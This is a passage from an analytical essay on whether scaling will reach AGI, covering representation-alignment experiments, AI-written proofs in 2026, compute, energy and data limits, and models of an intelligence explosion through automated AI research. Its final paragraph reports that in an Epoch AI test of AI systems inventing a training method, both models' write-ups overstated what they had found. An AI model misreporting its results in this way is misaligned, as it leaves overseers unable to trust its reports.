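To measure agreement between text and image networks, the researchers took 1,024 images paired with texts. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours in the text network and in an image network, then counted how many appeared in both lists. Their 109-million-parameter network scored 0.184, higher than the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, which scored 0.154. On the same collection of texts, next-word prediction needed 900 million samples to reach the agreement that good views reached with 21.6 million, about 42 times as many.

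The 42-fold saving is the better evidence, because both methods used the same texts and the same size of network. Outperforming much larger models is weaker evidence. According to *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for users of the PyTorch software, a captioning program that relies on an image network wrote most of the training text. Such text may well suit the way an image network represents similarity. A score of 0.184 also means that the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten.

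The paper also contains a theorem that networks trained on good views of the same world learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. Two maps of a town can agree in the same way when one has north at the top and the other has east. The proof assumes that the best solution is unique except for rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, shows that this assumption fails in the simplest case. If both views always reveal exactly the same state of the world, training only requires that each state get one consistent list of numbers. Similar states, such as two kitchens, then need not get similar lists, and two perfect solutions can disagree completely. Li accepts that the experiments are still evidence that some views are better than others.

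The study supports the narrow claim that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to learn some things. It hardly proves the broader claim that size does not make a language model good, though *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) presented it to French readers as possible proof. The study compared how well models agree with an image network about which captions are alike, not how well they answer questions, write programs or plan journeys. It also did not test world models in LeCun's sense, since Balestriero and LeCun exclude from their analysis the JEPAs that predict the result of an action.

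### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have done best in mathematics, but they should do worst there if errors compounded as LeCun's formula implies, because one false step can invalidate a thousand-step proof.

FrontierMath is the research group Epoch AI's test of very hard math problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

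After the test problems, whose answers were already known, AI helped settle open questions. On 23 November 2026, Scott Aaronson recounts on his blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table of 20 rows and columns, each formula has more than two quintillion terms. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, and the theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut as tables grow. The same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*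 (Braverman, 2026) describes the mood among mathematicians as "a mix of fascination and unease".

These proofs show that systems built on language models can keep a very long argument coherent and reach results that were not in their training data, which rules out the strong versions of two complaints. A defender of Marcus might object that the proofs recombine known techniques, but most proofs by people do that too.

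A better reply from sceptics is that mathematics is a special case. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls it the best possible case for AI agents. A theorem's statement specifies exactly what counts as success, and the proof checker Lean can accept or reject each attempt without a person reading it. In the formula, a checker pushes the share of detected errors close to 100%, although even Lean has had bugs that let false proofs through. Most office work has no such checker. No program can certify that a marketing plan is good, and writing a specification precise enough for a machine to check can take more work than doing the job. Kruer notes that processor projects typically employ about three specification and validation engineers for every designer.

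He also thinks that models generalise well only in a small neighbourhood of the tasks they trained on, and that agents, like gifted interns, need a lot of supervision. As evidence, he points out that software companies still employ mediocre engineers who would score far below the models they supervise. This gives his view some support, but companies are slow to reorganise and engineers do more than write code. The claim about small neighbourhoods is hard to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3, where the games used for scoring were new to the models, unless all grid games count as a single neighbourhood.

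Marcus likewise expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an Epoch AI analysis, provides some support for this. It gave Astra a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. But computers can test software too, so the lack of a checker does not explain the lower software score, and the fact that another company's language model scored higher is not evidence against language models.

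Another reply is that proving things is different from having ideas. IT Home cites a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that language models lack the creative leap of human genius and would need simulated physical experience to develop it. The foundation behind ARC is planning a fourth test, for early 2027, aimed at what it calls the "invention gap". Braverman also wants mathematicians to decide which questions are worth asking, but he says this is because the goals are theirs. He is happy for machines to help propose and explore questions, and he gives no reason in his essay to think they would be bad at it.

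### Is it still scaling?

Developers built the systems behind these results by adding reinforcement learning and harnesses to text predictors, not just by making the predictors bigger. Whether the critics of scaling were wrong therefore depends on whether those additions count as scaling.

Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often against great hostility, found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds them. He has a point about what the system does. But he and his allies usually wanted engineers to build the symbolic machinery in, and Astra apparently developed its shorthand while solving the games. His opponents predicted roughly this, that a neural network would learn to write symbols when they were useful.

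The dispute over Astra's ARC score repeats this disagreement on a smaller scale. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the jump from 62.7% to 99.9%. The December results suggest that the model and the software matter about equally. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, a spread of 31 points. Switching to the adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points and Gemini's by 48. The missing idea in this case was modest, since the adapter gives the model back its own earlier reasoning but contains no knowledge of the games and cannot play them.

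Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It is decades old, and LeCun himself described how it trained programs to play Go. Developers scale it by using more computation to make more attempts at more problems, so they can fairly call it a second kind of scaling. But it trains the model to succeed at a task rather than to continue a text, so a critic who said in 2023 that predicting text would not be enough can fairly say that the companies came to agree.

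The claim that scaling will not reach AGI can therefore mean two things. One is that next-word prediction alone would not reach AGI, even with more data and computation. The companies' behaviour supports this, since they stopped relying on next-word prediction alone. The other is that language models will still fall short after reinforcement learning, tools and memory are added. The evidence from 2026 counts heavily against the confident form of this second prediction in mathematics and self-contained puzzles, but much less in physical work or jobs that take months to learn. AAAI asked its respondents about "current AI approaches", so their answers don't show which prediction they accepted, and they answered before most of this evidence existed.

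## The argument that computing power and data will run out

Someone impressed by what AI systems did in 2026 can still expect progress to stall, because training and running these systems takes chips, electricity and data. Tim Dettmers makes this case in a blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025). He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. Dettmers complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area treat AGI as a pure idea and forget that computation is physical.

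A week later Dan Fu published a reply called "Yes, AGI Can Happen", which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the small programs that control how a chip does its arithmetic. Both men specialise in getting more performance from the same hardware.

Dettmers's argument has five steps:

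1. Computing requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic, and moving data improves more slowly.
2. Each equal step of progress takes several times the resources of the previous one.
3. Better chips used to cover the difference, but they have almost stopped improving.
4. Companies therefore have to pay the full, exponentially rising cost, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".
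5. AGI will not happen.

### Why chips wait for data

A chip has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units before it can multiply them. Dettmers points out that the three levels of a chip's cache, its fast nearby memory, use the same technology, but the larger levels are slower because the data has further to travel. Smaller transistors have improved arithmetic far more than memory. He says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

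Each step of a language model's answer therefore takes as long as the slower of the two jobs. jianyuh (2026), in *token economics*, gives the rule in notes on a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope:

t ≥ max(t<sub>compute</sub>, t<sub>memory</sub>)

Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of one byte each, and a chip can read 3 trillion bytes and do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. To produce one word fragment, the chip has to read every parameter, which takes 10 milliseconds, and do two operations with each, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If it serves 100 users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, so it produces 100 fragments in the same 10 milliseconds. Beyond about 167 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and adding users no longer increases the chip's total output. In practice, the chip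 reaches this limit with fewer users, because it also has to read the stored data for each user's conversation.

Dettmers sees the waiting as a physical barrier, while Fu sees unused capacity.

### Diminishing returns in numbers

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computation, data or parameters. A simple version for computation is

error = A / C<sup>0.05</sup>

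where C is the amount of computation and A is a constant. It leaves out the error that no amount of training can remove, since nobody can predict every next word. The exponent is close to the one that Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models in 2020.

| Computation | Remaining error | Reduction from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
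| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 |

Each row uses ten times as much computation as the one above, and the error falls by slightly less each time. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computation.

Dettmers believes in scaling laws, and the table supports his second step. But prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do. In LeCun's formula for long chains of reasoning, halving a 1% error rate raises the chance of completing 500 steps from 0.7% to 8%. The rule that linear progress needs exponential resources therefore depends on how one measures progress. Dettmers also applies the rule to science in general, and cites particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled out theories. AI research may follow the same path, but the comparison doesn't show when.

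Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. As long as each new generation did much more work per dollar, a company could move down the table at a roughly steady cost. Dettmers says that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that most later gains came from features that designers can add only once.

Dettmers's clearest example of a hardware improvement nearing its limit is numerical precision. Chips used to store each parameter in 16 bits, then in 8, and now in 4, and each halving also halves the data to be moved. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the storage for each parameter to a quarter. Since a number needs at least one bit, designers could make another cut that large at most once, and Dettmers, who has researched this question, thinks 4 bits is already about the limit. He expects improvements to racks, the cabinets in which dozens of GPUs work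 together, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, also predicts that GPU progress will stop, though between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. Neither prediction implies that prices will stop falling, because manufacturers that make the same chip for ten years usually learn to make it more cheaply.

### Fu's reply

Fu accepts that hardware has limits but says current systems are nowhere near them. According to Together AI, he estimates that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically do. When the finished models answer users, the share is often below 10%, as one would expect if the chips have to wait for data.

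Baobao Algorithm Notes calculates about 37% for the same model in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* Both figures may be right, because a chip can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. A run that reaches 37% of the 16-bit maximum therefore reaches only about 18% of the 8-bit maximum.

If Fu's 20% is correct, perfect software would make training five times faster. Training in 4-bit arithmetic, which he also recommends, might double the speed again. The combined gain would be tenfold, the "order of magnitude" that Together AI promises, but that is only one row of the table, and it is another one-off improvement of the kind Dettmers describes. It is a good answer to the claim that the limit is one or two years away, but it doesn't show that there is no limit. Trask, in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, thinks the waste is far greater, and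 that AI companies are cutting it about tenfold a year even though they care more about having the best model than about reducing waste.

Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. A company has to install chips, train a model for months and test it before releasing it, so the models available in late 2025 were trained on older chips. By the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, the world had 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power.

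Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If each of the 3.4 million chips can do 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves Fu's 20% of that rate, together they could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 20 hours. No company could use them all for one model, because they are spread around the world and busy with other work, but a shortage of chips did not keep those models below 10<sup>26</sup>.

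### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The estimate doesn't show whether chips are improving, since companies can add computing power by buying more chips of the same quality.

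Epoch AI also estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. This is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's statement that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully, although some of the gain may come from the rack-level improvements he expected to continue for a year or two.

The biggest gap in his argument concerns algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same result from less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations one year takes 10<sup>25</sup> the next. Kaplan agrees that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

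By a rough calculation, if the computation available for training grew as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms improved sixfold a year, the combined effect would be 15-fold, or about 1.2 rows of the table each year. If computation stopped growing, algorithms alone would still provide about 0.8 rows a year, so progress on this measure would slow by about a third.

That estimate is probably too optimistic. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would slow progress on algorithms too. Dettmers also expects researchers to run short of ideas, because most new ideas refine old ones. He thinks the transformer, the design behind current language models, is close to the physical optimum. Kaplan's account of rapid gains in 2026 doesn't fit that expectation well, but one more year of such gains isn't enough to show that they will last.

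Electricity is a firmer constraint. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and AI to account for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). If chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, they would rise almost 100-fold. Doubling electricity use could support that growth only if chips did far more work per unit of energy, which Dettmers says they won't. If he is right, growth in computing power has to slow well before 2030.

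The agency also lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), the industry analyst Dylan Patel predicts that by 2030 the main limit on AI computing power will be the supply of chip-printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Forecasters have predicted a limit of this sort before. *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the computation used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. It calculated that the supply of chips would make this pace impossible by December 2025, or December 2026 at the latest. The pace would have multiplied training computation by more than 300 million in eight years, and it did not last. But in those same years language models went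 from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems.

### What running out of text would limit

A company with unlimited chips could still run out of training data. A sceptic in *will scaling work*, an older dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models need 100,000 times more data than exists. The sceptic concedes that images, video and training repeatedly on the same text would help, but says these are one-time gains, while the demand for data keeps growing exponentially.

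The shortage of text is real. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, the internet will not produce new data fast enough to sustain the present pace of AI progress after 2028. They add that human experts may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that outperforms them.

However, a shortage of human writing limits only the methods that learn from it. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check needs no new text, and the supply of such problems is practically endless. Self-generated data now works well in mathematics and programming, although the sceptic doubted that it ever would.

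A computer can check a proof in seconds, but testing whether a drug prevents strokes may take thousands of patients and several years, and it yields a single answer with a margin of error. Chan and colleagues name biology as a field where progress might depend on such slow, costly feedback. Similarly, Dettmers says that robots improve with data much as language models do, but that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. The exhaustion of internet text therefore matters most for work that is hard to check, unless skills learned in mathematics and programming carry over to it, and nobody yet knows how far they do.

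### A ceiling, a slowdown or a higher price

To prove that physical limits on computation rule out AGI, Dettmers would need to estimate both how much computation is available and how much AGI requires. He discusses the first at length but doesn't estimate the second, so the limits he describes could be above or below what AGI would need.

Dettmers's comparison with the brain doesn't support his argument. He argues that human brains cannot grow larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two of them, and that digital computers are approaching a similar limit. But a data centre can be connected to another power station. In an earlier comment, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts and packs its computation far more densely than silicon ever could. Density matters much less in a data centre, which has far more room than a skull. Epoch AI lists the largest AI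 data centre operating in September 2026 at 946 megawatts, enough to run 47 million brains. Even if its hardware were a million times less efficient than a brain, it would have enough power to match one. The power comparison doesn't show whether anyone knows how to train such a system.

Other estimates of the physical limits are much higher than Dettmers's. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* suggests that better software could multiply the useful output of computing power by about 10<sup>13</sup>, and better chips of the current kind could multiply it by about 100. The software figure is speculative because it depends on algorithms nobody has invented. But the estimate for chips alone conflicts with his view that meaningful improvement is over.

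The premises support a slowdown much better. Growth in computing power has already fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, limits on electricity will probably reduce it further, and the one-off gains that both men describe will run out. How much progress would slow depends mainly on algorithms.

Limits on computing power are also a reason to expect AGI to be more expensive. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, notes that one very large OpenAI model cost 15 times as much per word fragment at launch as the company's mainstream model, GPT-4o, and infers that it needed about 15 times as many GPUs. OpenAI could build it, but customers would choose it only for work where the difference in quality was worth 15 times the price. Similarly, a system could match people at every intellectual task but be too expensive to use for most of them. It would count as AGI under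 most definitions, but not as the AI Impacts surveys' "high-level machine intelligence", which has to be cheaper than human workers.

Some of Dettmers's reasoning is about price. He counts physical work as part of AGI but thinks much of it is not worth automating. Sewing sleeves onto a T-shirt, for example, is an unsolved problem in robotics that he thinks has little economic importance. In a January 2026 post, he argued that even an agent capable of any task could not do every task at once, because GPUs are finite, so people would still have to decide what to use them for. This claim is more convincing than the title of his December post, and it is compatible with AGI.

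### Who finds the argument weighty

No large survey shows how many researchers agree with Dettmers. The AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI may have been thinking of costs or something else.

Dettmers and Fu both know hardware well and still disagree, so that knowledge evidently doesn't settle the matter. Their circumstances may have influenced their views. Dettmers's group at the Allen Institute for AI began building its coding agents with 32 GPUs, so he is used to working with limited computing power. Fu's employer has a commercial interest in the idea that better software can get much more out of existing chips.

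The argument also appeals to some people who think well of present AI. Dettmers dictated his December post to an AI model, which wrote more than 95% of the text, and he has since urged researchers to "use agents or be left behind". When he and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI's impact would depend on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

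Many researchers who expect rapid progress take the same physical limits seriously but don't draw his conclusion. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, list computing power and data among the main things that could slow AI research. They consider the evidence mixed on whether limits on computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion.

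## The argument against an intelligence explosion

If chips become scarce, AI companies will depend more on better algorithms, and AI systems may soon be inventing them. I. J. Good thought that AI improving AI would inevitably lead to an intelligence explosion. Many critics accept that machines may match people at research but expect this self-improvement to be slow or to gradually stop.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

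François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a smart person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as a factory gains little from a faster conveyor belt if its other machines stay slow. He added that if intelligence alone gave people great power, those with the highest IQs would be solving the world's major problems, but most of them are not.

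Chollet also argued that no individual could design a superhuman AI. That would take a whole civilisation a long time, with books, computers and the efforts of countless people, and an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would be only one more contributor. Civilisation already improves itself, since people use better tools to make better tools, yet he thought science advanced only linearly. He estimated that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although far more physicists were working in the later period.

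Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He repeatedly asked why Chollet's premises would not also prove that people cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and the cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than the others, but people have walked on the Moon. He also argued that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the small differences between them are weak evidence about what other designs could do.

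The comparison between chimpanzees and people is a good answer to the argument from clever people, but it isn't evidence about speed, because that gap took millions of years to open. As evidence of speed, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and far surpassed what people had learned over centuries. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and gets a clear result from each. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train a model with it, which takes chips and time.

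Yudkowsky thought world GDP was enough to refute the claim that self-improving systems grow only linearly. GDP has grown exponentially, but at a few per cent a year, which is too slow to call an explosion. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, and blamed human bureaucracies.

Chollet's point about civilisation is easier to answer now that companies can run many copies of one model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10<sup>13</sup> word fragments a day. Models produce about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty. If designing better AI takes a civilisation, one company might be able to run something of that size. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much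 to run as today's systems, and it doesn't include the computing power the AI researchers would need for experiments.

In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. Towell accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but rejects most of the rest of Chollet's argument. The comparison counts against superintelligence only if people are already near that bound. On Chollet's own benchmark, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester, which suggests that typical people are not.

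The 2017 essay also relied on the no free lunch theorem, which is no better an argument against an intelligence explosion than against AGI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he "got profoundly annoyed" by this use of the theorem.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more careful version in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

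Thorstad shows how strong that claim is by comparing growth rates. A quantity that grows 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows more than a thousandfold before 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Fast growth often levels off. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

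Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI to level off is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are hard to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, so chipmakers had to spend far more on research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be hard to find no matter who was looking.

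He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole runs only ten times faster. He also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computation has brought only linear gains in performance.

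The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was not so far above average in ability but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers.

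Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is convincing, but his evidence from games is weaker because it depends on the rating scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points higher about a hundred times as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

The bottleneck example also leaves room for a tenfold speed-up. That is far less than the growth Thorstad argues against, but at ten times today's pace, a year of AI progress would take about five weeks, which Chan and colleagues would call an intelligence explosion. Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention. Even if he is right that no machine will soon be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, Chan and colleagues could still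 be right that several years of progress might fit into a few months.

AI research also differs from fishing because its discoveries can increase the number of researchers. A more efficient AI system lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, whereas a new drug does not discover other drugs. New discoveries still get harder to make, so the effect on progress depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

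### When each doubling comes faster

Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Once the software has doubled in efficiency, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the last one did. Compared with the last doubling, the next one therefore takes

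2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long. If *r* is exactly 1, the harder problems and the extra researchers cancel out. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5.4 years |
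| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1 week |

Software goes on improving in every row, so AI can improve AI without causing an explosion.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more complicated model:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour, which grows in proportion to A once research is fully automated. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time, and *r* is λ divided by β. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last, which matches the simpler formula if λ is 1.

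Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, each doubling would take 82% as long, and the tenfold speed-up would come after about 23 months. The slower figure is easier to believe, because a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.

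Both versions also predict infinite progress in a finite time, about 19 months with the figures used. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down before then, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how well they describe a research workforce that doubles every few months.

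### Where the estimates come from

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of published papers, as a measure of research effort, with the rate of software improvement in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

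The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. For language models, the analysis gives a 90% probability that *r* lies between 1.07 and 3.21. In the other two fields, the ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the same data are compatible with both a runaway process and one that fades.

These ranges also leave out doubts about the data. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress that seems to result from research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make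 them too low.

The model also treats an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out, however, that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. One brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. If so, gains in ability could matter more than the model allows, though ability may also be harder to increase than efficiency.

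Ho and Whitfill's second method avoids counting papers by using OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight because it took roughly that share of research spending. Their figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

### Computing power for experiments

That two-thirds share creates a bigger problem for the idea of an explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research needs both researchers and computing power, but only the number of researchers grows, a standard economic formula would cut every estimate of *r* to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63. With the λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling would then take about 46% longer than the last instead of 24% less time. Chan and colleagues use the unadjusted figures to predict a tenfold speed-up, provided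 no other bottleneck emerges.

The size of the adjustment depends on how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. A team short of chips can compensate, up to a point, by choosing its experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that limit with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave conflicting results. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the model that applies rules out an explosion through software alone.

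Nobody has established whether experiments have to grow. A small experiment may not show what works in a very large model, but companies already extrapolate successfully from very small ones, and more research could improve their methods. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. Only a few companies could afford such a test at the largest scale.

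Even a firm bottleneck might leave room for an explosion. Suppose that research output is

(½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where K is computing power, L is research labour and both start at 1. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. With ρ at −0.2, unlimited labour makes the second term vanish and leaves ½<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives this cap as about 30 for the same ρ. At 30 times today's pace, a year of progress would take 12 days. With ρ at −1, however, the cap would be only 2. Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both inputs.

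### Data, stubborn tasks and slow training

A shortage of data may matter less for AI research than for other work. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves, so it generates its own feedback. This favours a loop in which AI gets better at AI research, but the resulting system would not necessarily be as good at biology or other work that is slow to test.

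Tasks that resist automation are harder to assess. Thorstad calculates that if people still had to do a tenth of the work at today's speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the share of automated tasks rises fast enough. In one simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. That result depends on the model's assumptions, including feedback through hardware and the wider economy as well as software, and it doesn't show which tasks AI will fail to take over. Epoch AI's *Toward an ONET for AI R&D* has made a start on this question by rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates each.

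Long training runs could also limit the acceleration, since the largest can take three months or more. If every doubling in the Chan model needed a new run of that length, the acceleration would stop at the third doubling, which would otherwise take only 2.6 months. Developers can improve an AI model after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either could help. They found no direct evidence on how much of an obstacle training time would be.

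In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert expected AI to become reliable at many tasks without becoming intelligent enough to transform any one field. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that forecast for mathematics. People can test directly whether AI research is more like proving theorems or more like ordinary software work.

### Testing AI as a researcher

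In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

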